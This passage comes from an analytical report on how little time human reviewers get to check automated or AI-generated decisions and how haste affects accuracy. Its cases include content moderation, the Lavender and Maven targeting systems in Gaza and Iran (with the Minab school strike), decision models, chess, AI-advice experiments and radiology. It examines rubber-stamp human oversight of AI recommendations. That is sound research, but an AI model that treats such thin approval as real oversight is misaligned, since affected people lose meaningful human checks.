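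None of the platform figures above includes handling time, so it is unclear whether moderators have received more of it. The limited testimony from Meta suggests that they may not have. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Guardian interviews in which employees described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. The employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

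Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better than people across millions of simple posts and worse on a satirical post in a language it handles badly. Meta's comparison also depends on how much time the human reviewers had, since at 20 seconds per post it would be comparing AI with hurried people.

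### The case for speed

Slow decisions do harm as well. A threat or a video of an attack can reach most of its audience within hours, and *QUEST* notes that a post's spread keeps changing while the post waits for a decision. If a user has reported the post but no software has hidden it, it stays up by default. When software has removed a legitimate post by mistake, delay keeps it offline, perhaps until the event it concerned is over.

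Most of the delay comes from the queue. TikTok reviews 88.7% of the content that users flag within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today, so more than a tenth waits at least a day. Another 40 seconds of review makes almost no difference to a post that has waited nine hours, but it delays the posts behind it. A hundred moderators who take 20 seconds per post can decide 18,000 an hour, but only 6,000 if they take a minute. If 18,000 keep arriving, the backlog grows by 12,000 an hour, and if 2% of those are harmful, another 240 harmful posts stay online each hour.

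The argument for speed is therefore strongest when a platform will not hire more people and the violations are easy to recognise. It is weaker for a post whose meaning depends on a joke or a local dispute, because a quick decision may be wrong. A platform can also review fast-spreading posts first, or down-rank a doubtful post so that fewer people see it while a moderator decides. Down-ranking took the moderator in India twice as many steps as removal.

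## How long do people get to approve a strike target?

An Israeli intelligence officer who approved people as bombing targets in Gaza described spending about 20 seconds on each, roughly as long as the moderators in India get for a post. Unlike the mistaken removal of a post, a strike can't be undone. Militaries keep their logs secret, so outsiders depend on unnamed officers, official statements and leaked findings. The times reported in these sources range from seconds to hours per target.

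### How Lavender marked people

The officer was one of six who spoke anonymously for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call. All six had served in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) during the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said the Lavender software uses mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

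The software learns from data about known members and looks for people who resemble them. Later in 2024, The Washington Post reported from its own investigation that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise a person's score. People with high scores became potential targets. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, but the number depended on where officers set the threshold. "B.", the senior officer who described the 20-second check, said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, because their superiors kept demanding more.

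In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior militant before the army could bomb that person at home. This was manageable for a few dozen names. About two weeks into the new war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants without looking at the underlying intelligence.

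A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't identify the people outside it whom the software marked wrongly. If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, that is 3,700 people. The true share may have been higher, since the sample only applies to the threshold and the definition of a militant in use when it was taken. B. recalled that a broader definition included police officers and civil defence workers.

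### What a 20-second check can catch

The officers said the only remaining identity check for junior targets was whether the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An officer could often tell the target's sex from a voice recording. B. did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value as a human".

Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that ten of those 100 are women. An officer who always identifies a target's sex correctly by voice will stop the ten women and approve the 90 wrongly marked men. The detection rate is 10%, and the share of mistakes falls only from 10% of marked people to 9.1% of approved targets. The detection rate for wrongly marked men is zero, because a male civilian passes the check just as a male militant does.

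Spending longer on the same check would not help, because a reviewer who listens to a man's voice for two minutes still cannot tell whether he belongs to Hamas. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. A reviewer listening for a male voice would miss those mistakes, though he could catch the error if the phone had gone to the member's wife.

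B.'s account also suggests that the check was deliberately short. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a shift for other work. Another officer defended the policy, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person as a result.

The Washington Post described more varied practice. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at a targeting centre. Many of them had to vet suggestions from Lavender and from the Gospel, a related system for buildings and other sites, which took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. One person told the newspaper that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was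 male. That supports B.'s account, though the newspaper's source could be one of the same six officers.

The differences between these times add up to a lot over a list of 37,000 people. The table assumes that all 300 soldiers vet for eight hours a day, which overstates the army's review capacity.

| Time per target | Total hours for 37,000 people | Time needed by 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
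| 3 minutes | 1,850 | Just over six hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The army could therefore have spent three minutes on everyone on the list, but investigating each person for five hours would have taken about eleven weeks. The other way to make time for such investigations would have been to shorten the list.

### The Israeli army's account

The IDF denies that it approved targets in this way. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst independently examines the intelligence and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that nobody may treat a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient proof. In its reply to the Guardian, which published the same six officers' accounts, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence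 and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

A 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, makes that last denial hard to accept. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. Like the IDF, he stressed that people make the final decisions.

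The dispute over review is harder to settle because the IDF describes what its rules require, without giving a time per target, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts at least partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination, and a tired analyst can record that it was done after listening to a voice for 20 seconds. But the IDF also says it assesses every strike individually, which is hard to reconcile with the officers' description of blanket approval for whole lists. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

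Several approvals in a row also add less protection than they seem to if only the analyst checks whether the target is a militant. A commander who weighs the expected civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant usually assumes that the person is one. Former officials told The Washington Post that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not easily know which ones to question.

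### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack on the same screen. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels.

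According to CSIS, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or about 325 excluding the first day.

If one person approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they would have an average of 86 seconds for each. The number of approvers is not public. Twenty approvers who each worked 12 hours would average about 14 minutes per target, or about 7 minutes if two people had to approve each target separately.

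The division also assumes that people vetted the targets on the day of the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had spent several years developing potential targets in Iran and had reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Suppose 800 of the first 1,000 targets came from older lists and needed only a one-minute final check. Twenty approvers would finish those in about 13 hours of combined work and have 227 hours left for the 200 new targets, or 68 minutes each, so no target would get close to the 14-minute average.

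### Did the speed cost rigour?

CSIS argues that the Maven system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The best support for this is a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, an hour of work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software did most of the gathering, a team could spend six minutes on each target instead of an hour without cutting the time for analysis.

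Another CSIS figure is harder to reconcile with unchanged rigour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell known for its efficiency, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell by about 99%. Cukor said 3% of the old time went on analysis, so even if the new team spent no time gathering data, it would have had only about a third as much time to think about each target.

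This calculation is rough because Cukor was giving an informal estimate, many of the 2,000 may have had jobs unrelated to analysis, and the software now does part of the analysis. The comparison shows only that far fewer people could produce the same output. CSIS would need the error rates of both teams to support the claim about rigour, and it gives neither.

*The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli that does not represent the position of its publisher, the British think tank RUSI, argues the opposite, that the Iran campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". Oktenli contrasts the campaign with the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had chosen and tested the weapons over several years, so the crews had few important decisions left to make.

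Oktenli relies on Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said that AI tools turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Cooper may have meant searching and combining data, which can speed up greatly without anyone thinking less. Oktenli offers no approval times either, and concedes that a few nuclear sites observed for years were easier targets than a long list. His practical proposal is more persuasive. Whatever the pace, he wants a fixed point at which someone must confirm that the information is current and others can inspect that decision. NATO allies, for example, can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks their national rules, but their representative needs time to look at the target first.

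### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though some estimates are lower. The site had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

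The US military's preliminary inquiry concluded that its own forces had probably hit the school by accident. Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Central Command received the findings of a fuller investigation in April, but officials then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The account below therefore relies on people who spoke to reporters.

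Two press accounts of the Iran school strike mainly blame old data. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that reviewers who saw the outdated record had little reason to doubt the target. More time with the same record would probably not have changed their minds. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected.

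Haste may also have contributed to the strike. In July, CNN's sources said that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the sources said that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the process did have a step for questioning old data, contrary to what Oktenli says, but people could skip it.

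None of these sources gives the time anyone spent approving the school as a target, so we can't tell whether a longer review would have prevented the strike. A review that compared the old record with a recent satellite image might have prevented it, because the reviewer could have seen the entrances and the play area. If each comparison takes ten minutes, checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. Analysts could have checked the targets on the older lists before the war began.

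## What happens to accuracy when a decision is made faster?

Insurers, platforms and armies seldom publish error rates for their human reviewers, let alone at different speeds. Much of the evidence on how speed affects accuracy therefore comes from mathematical models of choice and from tasks where researchers can check every answer, such as chess positions, logic puzzles and images of tissue.

### The drift-diffusion model

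Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a proposed denial is right or wrong. Every second spent on the file adds some evidence, part of it misleading. The model adds it all up in a running total, x, which starts at zero. Evidence that the denial is right moves the total up, and evidence that it is wrong moves it down:

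dx = β dt + σ dW

The drift, β, is the useful evidence gained per second. It is large in magnitude when the case is easy or the reviewer is skilled, and negative when the denial is wrong. The noise, σ, sets the size of the random steps dW, which average zero. After t seconds, the useful evidence adds up to βt. The random steps partly cancel out, so the typical size of their sum is only σ√t.

*Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2018) describes two ways a decision can end. Someone may demand an answer at a set time, or the decider may keep gathering evidence until the total reaches a threshold they chose. The 50-second limit that moderators in Kenya reported works much like a set time.

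Suppose that the time is set and that right and wrong denials are equally common. When time runs out, the reviewer answers "right" if the total is above zero and "wrong" if it is below. For a denial that is right, the total follows a bell curve with mean βt and standard deviation σ√t. The reviewer is correct if the total ends above zero, so:

accuracy = Φ(β√t/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Wrong denials give the same result by symmetry. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, use a more general version to plan how long an operator should study the evidence a drone brings back.

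The table uses invented values, β = 0.25 and σ = 1, and cuts the time to a quarter and then to a sixteenth.

| Thinking time | Useful evidence (βt) | Typical noise (σ√t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 seconds (t) | 16 | 8 | 97.7% |
| 16 seconds (t/4) | 4 | 4 | 84.1% |
| 4 seconds (t/16) | 1 | 2 | 69.1% |

With no time, the reviewer can only guess and is right half the time. The first four seconds add 19 percentage points to accuracy, while the last 48 add fewer than 14. Returns diminish from the start because, in the formula, the ratio of evidence to noise grows with the square root of time, so a reviewer needs four times as long to double it.

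### The fixed part of each case

A reviewer has to open the file, read it and find the relevant passage before weighing anything. If this takes a fixed time t₀, only T − t₀ of the total time T is left for the decision, and accuracy becomes Φ(β√(T − t₀)/σ).

Suppose the fixed part takes 32 seconds and the reviewer has a total of 96 seconds. That leaves 64 seconds for thinking, and accuracy is 97.7%. If a manager halves the total to 48 seconds, the fixed part still takes 32, so thinking time falls by three quarters, to 16 seconds, and accuracy drops to 84.1%. A total of 36 seconds leaves four seconds for thinking, and a total of 32 leaves none.

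Reviewers can shorten the fixed part somewhat by skimming, but they then collect worse evidence, which lowers β. An office can also shorten it without that loss, for instance by having files open at the relevant page. In the example, saving 16 seconds this way would double the thinking time of a reviewer with a 48-second limit.

### Curves that stay flat and then jump

Other models give an S-shaped curve. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, describe one known as Pew's model, in which the probability of recognising that an answer is true after t seconds is:

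P(t) = p₀ / (1 + e^−(at − b))

The ceiling p₀ is the best the person can do with unlimited time, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and the curve reaches half its ceiling at b/a seconds. With p₀ = 0.95, a = 0.5 and b = 10, the probability is 95% at 40 seconds, 94% at 30, 48% at 20 and less than 1% at 10. This curve suits a task whose steps are useless until the last one is done, such as finding a test result, finding the rule that applies to it and comparing the two.

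On such a curve, cutting the time from 40 seconds to 30 would lower the detection rate by less than one percentage point, but cutting it from 30 to 20 would halve the rate. An organisation that tested only the first cut might wrongly conclude that speed is harmless. The shape of the curve also affects how best to divide limited time among cases, since giving every case a little time may be worse than skipping some.

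The drift-diffusion model produces an S-shape too if the reviewer expects one answer from the start. In many queues most proposed decisions are right. If 98% are, a reviewer who knows this needs strong evidence before objecting. The surveillance model by Srivastava and colleagues represents the expectation as a head start for the running total:

x₀ = σ² ln(π/(1 − π)) / 2β

π is the share of proposed decisions that are right. With π = 0.98 and the same β and σ as before, the head start is 7.8. When a decision is wrong, the evidence pulls the total down by 0.25 a second on average, so it takes about 31 seconds just to cancel the head start.

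| Thinking time | Detection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 seconds | 85% | 99.6% |
| 32 seconds | 52% | 98.8% |
| 16 seconds | 17% | 98.2% |
| 4 seconds | Under 0.1% | 98.0% |

At four seconds per case, the reviewer approves almost everything the software proposes, but overall accuracy barely changes, as with the unopened spam folder. The errors are all proposals that the reviewer should have rejected.

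This reviewer counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. A reviewer who considers a missed error much worse would allow a smaller head start, and would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Instructions and training can therefore change the detection rate even when the time per case stays the same.

### When reviewers set their own pace

A reviewer without a time limit can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the model, this means stopping when the total reaches a threshold, η, above or below zero. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the standard formulas for the error rate and the average decision time:

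error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2βη/σ²))

average time = (η/β) tanh(βη/σ²)

With balanced cases and the same β and σ, a reviewer who decides once the evidence reaches a threshold of 7.5 is 97.7% accurate and takes 29 seconds per case on average. A reviewer who has to spend the same time on every case needs 64 seconds for that accuracy. The first reviewer saves time on files where the evidence accumulates quickly and spends it on files where the evidence stays mixed. A strict time limit per case prevents this, so it reduces accuracy more than a daily target that allows the same average time.

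Reviewers who choose their own pace may also choose a low threshold. Nguyen and colleagues work out which threshold produces the most correct decisions per unit of time. If each case again has a fixed part of 32 seconds, that threshold is only 2.6, which means six seconds of thinking on average and an accuracy of 79%. In an hour the reviewer would get 75 cases right and 20 wrong, compared with 58 right and about one wrong at the higher threshold. An employer who rewards correct decisions and ignores mistakes therefore encourages reviewers to use the lower threshold, even without setting a time limit.

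### Why quick decisions are often right

When people choose their own pace, their slowest decisions are often their least accurate, largely because they spend more time on harder cases.

The formulas show how this happens. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a drift of 0.5, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.125, and the reviewer uses the threshold of 7.5 for both. Easy cases take 15 seconds on average, and the reviewer almost never gets them wrong. Hard cases take 44 seconds on average, and the reviewer gets 13% of them wrong. A manager who looked at the log would find that the quick decisions were more accurate. If the manager then made everyone decide after 15 seconds, reviewers would get 31% of the hard cases wrong.

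*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) gives another reason why slower decisions can be less accurate. In the simplest model, the threshold of evidence for deciding stays the same, so slow and quick decisions are equally accurate among equally difficult cases. But people often don't know in advance how far apart the two answers are. If the evidence is still balanced after a long look, they can infer that the answers are close and that further study is unlikely to help. It then makes sense to lower the threshold, which makes late decisions less accurate.

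Fudenberg and his co-authors developed this theory for choices between goods, where picking the slightly worse of two similar items matters little. In review, a wrong choice between two close answers can matter far more. A patient whose claim only just qualifies loses as much from a wrong denial as one whose claim clearly qualifies.

### Evidence from chess

Chess is useful for studying this because players decide how long to spend on each move and computers can assess the moves. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games played between 2014 and 2017. All the players were rated at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level, and most had two hours or more for a game. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart. For every other position, they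 used the program Stockfish 14 to search 24 moves ahead for the best move, then recorded whether the player had chosen it. Stockfish can be wrong, but it is far stronger than any human player.

The researchers compared moves by the same player within the same game. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a chance of playing the best move that was 2.3 percentage points lower. Part of this gap arose because players took longer when the position was complex or the two best moves were close in value. After the researchers adjusted for both factors and the time left on the clock, each extra minute was still associated with a 1.6-point lower chance.

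This doesn't mean that thinking makes grandmasters play worse, since they may think longer when a position confuses them for reasons that neither measure of difficulty captures. The study also found that, among moves that took equally long, players with another half hour on the clock were about two percentage points more likely to find the best move.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied online chess games in which each amateur had three minutes for the whole game. Computers have worked out the result of every possible move in positions with six pieces or fewer, so the researchers could tell for certain whether a move threw away a win or a draw. Here too, moves that took longer were more often blunders, even when players faced exactly the same position. The position's difficulty cannot explain that last result.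 Presumably some players recognised the position and knew what to do, while others had to work it out and sometimes failed.

The blunder rate was almost flat as long as a player had more than about ten seconds left on the clock, and rose sharply below that. Those ten seconds had to cover the rest of the game, so they are not a minimum time per move. Over most of the range, the difficulty of the position mattered more than the clock. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced positions where the share of losing moves was 20 percentage points higher.

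A short logged time is therefore weak evidence of a bad review, because an experienced reviewer may have recognised an easy case. It is much stronger evidence when the time is too short for the reviewer to have taken in the relevant facts, as with the 1.2 seconds in Cigna's documents. A short time limit on every case is different because it applies to hard cases too. To find out what a limit does, researchers have to impose one and compare the results with those of people who had more time.

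### Experiments with a time limit and AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with online volunteers who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle described a sick alien, its symptoms and a set of treatment rules, and the participant had to choose a medicine. The best medicine scored one point, and an acceptable but inferior one scored half a point. Some participants received advice from an AI, which the researchers set to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. On its own, the AI would have scored 70% of the available points.

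Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another showing the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. There was no penalty for running over. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the differences were small. With timers, those who saw the AI's advice before answering spent 39 seconds per puzzle instead of 48, and their score fell from 74% to 72%. They followed inferior or wrong advice 56% of the time instead of 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

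The effect was small partly because of the study's design. After working with a timer once, people kept up much of the pace without it, so the blocks without a timer were not a clean comparison. An employer who relaxes a quota may likewise find that reviewers keep hurrying out of habit.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave 316 people either timers throughout or none at all. The effects on reliance were much larger.

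| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Score | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the participant's own answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

With a timer, people who saw the AI's advice first nearly halved their time. Their accuracy fell only three points, from seven points above the AI's own to four, in large part because they followed the advice more readily when hurried and most of it was good. But they were worse at noticing bad advice, which is a reviewer's job.

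Asking people to answer before they saw the advice limited the damage but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure. This suggests that hurried people may keep whichever answer comes first, whether it is the AI's or their own. That would fit an experiment by Cao and others, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise an answer they had already given.

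The puzzles showed all the necessary information on one screen, and the participants had never done the task professionally. More recent experiments have studied people doing tasks closer to their normal work.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 experienced freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, in either one hour or four. The researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes and used a language model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI. A developer who took ten steps for a job that would have needed 20 scores 0.5. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Developers with one hour used the AI's output directly more often and went back and forth with the tool less.

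The experiment asked the developers ten questions about how their own program worked, but it did not measure how many errors they overlooked. Those who had handed more work to the AI generally answered worse, although some who used it to learn about unfamiliar code did well. The results are also weaker evidence than they may appear that haste increases reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues took that effect as established by earlier research and used it to check whether their new score worked. Two simpler measures, the share of AI-written code in the program and the developers' own reports of mental effort, did not clearly differ between the groups.

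### Pathologists with ten seconds

Of these experiments, the closest to professional review is *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each expert judged 20 images without help and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. For half of the images in each round, the experts had a countdown of ten seconds per image.

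Without AI, the average estimate was off by 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and by 15.3 with the countdown. With AI, the errors were smaller and the countdown made less difference (11.7 and 12.2 points). The effect of time pressure on accuracy is uncertain, because it was barely significant in a test of the estimates made without AI and not significant in the analysis that combined all four conditions.

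The effect on reliance was clearer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate completely, the experts averaged 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, also reports that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. They were less confident and paid less attention to whether the AI's estimate was close to their own.

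Rosbach and her co-authors also counted how often an expert abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. They called a judgment correct if it put the sample on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common genetic test. Experts abandoned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases (7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. Their mistakes in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 points compared with 19, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

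Across both conditions, the AI's advice turned 38 correct judgments about whether a sample was fit for testing into wrong ones, and 29 wrong judgments into correct ones. The experts' estimates still became more accurate on average, because the advice often moved them closer to the truth without moving them across the 25% cutoff. A laboratory that looked only at average error would conclude that the AI helped and would miss the slight increase in wrong judgments.

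Rosbach and colleagues note that research on other tasks is mixed, and that some studies found that people relied less on automation when time was short. They also note that a countdown differs from ordinary time pressure in a clinic, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with a long queue can finish an easy slide in five seconds and spend the time saved on a hard one.

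## How do radiologists, cytologists and other inspectors perform at higher speed?

Researchers in some medical specialties have measured both how fast examiners work and what they miss. Radiologists look for disease in scans, cytologists for abnormal cells on slides, and endoscopists for growths inside the bowel. A second examination or a later cancer can reveal what the first examination missed. In all three jobs, an examiner who finds nothing reports a normal result.

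Most of this research compares fast workers with slow ones, or busy days with quiet ones. These comparisons can mislead because careful people may also be slow. In a smaller number of experiments, researchers avoid this problem by telling people how fast to work.

### Radiologists at double speed

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, researchers measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that pace and 12 others of similar complexity twice as fast. They made six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%).

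A difference this large would be unlikely if speed had no effect (p = 0.032), but five people are too few to show how much accuracy radiologists in general would lose. One of the five did not make more major misses at the faster speed.

Speed seems to reduce accuracy less when the images are simple. In laboratory experiments, radiologists missed more cancers on chest X-rays when they had a second or less than when they had at least four seconds, but they did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They noticed obvious cancers almost every time in a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

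Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, randomly assigned 21 student radiographers to three groups. The students judged 30 X-rays, mostly of limbs, with 15 seconds per image, 30 seconds or no limit. The 15-second group was the most accurate, at 83%, compared with 78% and 75% in the other two groups. With seven students in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure helps or harms accuracy.

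The fastest students also raised fewer false alarms, though this too could be chance. Whitaker and Cox describe a similar result from an experiment by Edwards and others, in which 14 radiologists read 90 images at three speeds and made fewer false positives under time pressure. Nearly all coped with half their original time, but they said they could not have kept it up. Fewer false alarms may only mean that hurried people report fewer abnormalities of any kind. In that case, some of the time saved comes from accepting the default outcome more often.

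A CT scan is much harder to read quickly than an X-ray because it consists of hundreds of images. In an American malpractice case from 2020, lawyers used keystroke records to show that a radiologist who missed bleeding around a patient's brain had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on the scan of the head and neck. They calculated that this was half a second per image.

The time a radiologist spends on a whole scan is more informative than the time per image. A radiologist who reads 34 abdominal scans of 679 images each in seven hours, a plausible workload in private practice, has 1.1 seconds per image even without a break. But radiologists scroll through the images like a film and don't study each one separately. The number of images also depends on slice thickness, and a computer can cut the same scan into slices a fifth as thick, which gives five times as many images.

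### Errors on busy days

Larger studies of radiologists use hospital records rather than assigning reading speeds. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) examined 643 errors that one American medical centre recorded between 2014 and 2020, from more than 250,000 CT and MRI scans, mainly of the brain and spine.

| Scans read in the shift | Average time per scan in a nine-hour shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 scans |
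|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | At least 28 minutes | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 19 to 27 minutes | 1.88 |
| 67 to 90 | 6 to 8 minutes | 3.03 |

The times in the middle column are upper estimates for the evening shifts, which lasted only six hours. The highest error rate is 2.26 times the lowest, or 126% higher. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the difference as 226%.

The recorded rates are also far below the 2% to 6% that other studies report for major radiology errors. The hospital found errors mainly when radiologists corrected their own reports or rechecked a few randomly chosen scans, so it missed most of them. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They suspect busy shifts included more simple scans, which would make the true effect of volume larger than it appears. But they also set the boundaries between groups where the data differed most sharply,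 which tends to exaggerate the differences between them.

An even larger study covered 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, and found 4,294 major errors. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference can easily be misread as showing that radiologists were much less careful on busy shifts.

However, a radiologist who reads twice as many examinations in a shift has twice as many chances to make an error, even if they read each one equally well. If the error rate per examination were constant, shifts with an error would average about m + s²/m examinations, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for all shifts. With the study's figures, that is 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6, or about 121. The observed average of 119 is close to what we would expect if volume had no effect on accuracy. Dividing errors by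 examinations, as Ivanovic and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Time per scan can mislead in the opposite direction, by making slower reading look less accurate. Medical Xpress (2023) reports an earlier analysis by Ivanovic and others in which errors were more common on busy shifts (odds ratio 1.27) and on scans that took longer to read (1.18). As with the chess players, the most likely reason for the second result is that hard cases take longer.

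Not every study finds that speed matters much. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day, and the share that needed correction did not differ significantly. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London hospital in which speed appeared to play a smaller role in errors than other human and technical factors. Neither study assigned reading speeds, so radiologists could slow down when a scan worried them.

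### Tiredness without haste

High volume can reduce accuracy even when time per case stays the same. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 CT scans of the bowel read by seven specialist radiologists at two British hospitals. They counted polyps (growths on the bowel wall) only if a later examination or operation confirmed them. The radiologists found confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of patients on the first such scan of the day, but in 7.6% from the fifth scan onwards.

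At the faster hospital, the average time for a scan with no findings fell from about 20 minutes for the day's first scan to 16 for the fifth and later ones. At the slower hospital, the average time stayed the same, but detection also fell. Faster reading cannot explain that decline, so tiredness or boredom is more likely. Another possible explanation is that urgent scans were read first, though both hospitals normally read scans in date order.

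The radiologists reported polyps less often late in the sequence, but about 90% of the polyps they reported were real, in both the early and late cases. A manager who checked only the positive reports would have seen no decline.

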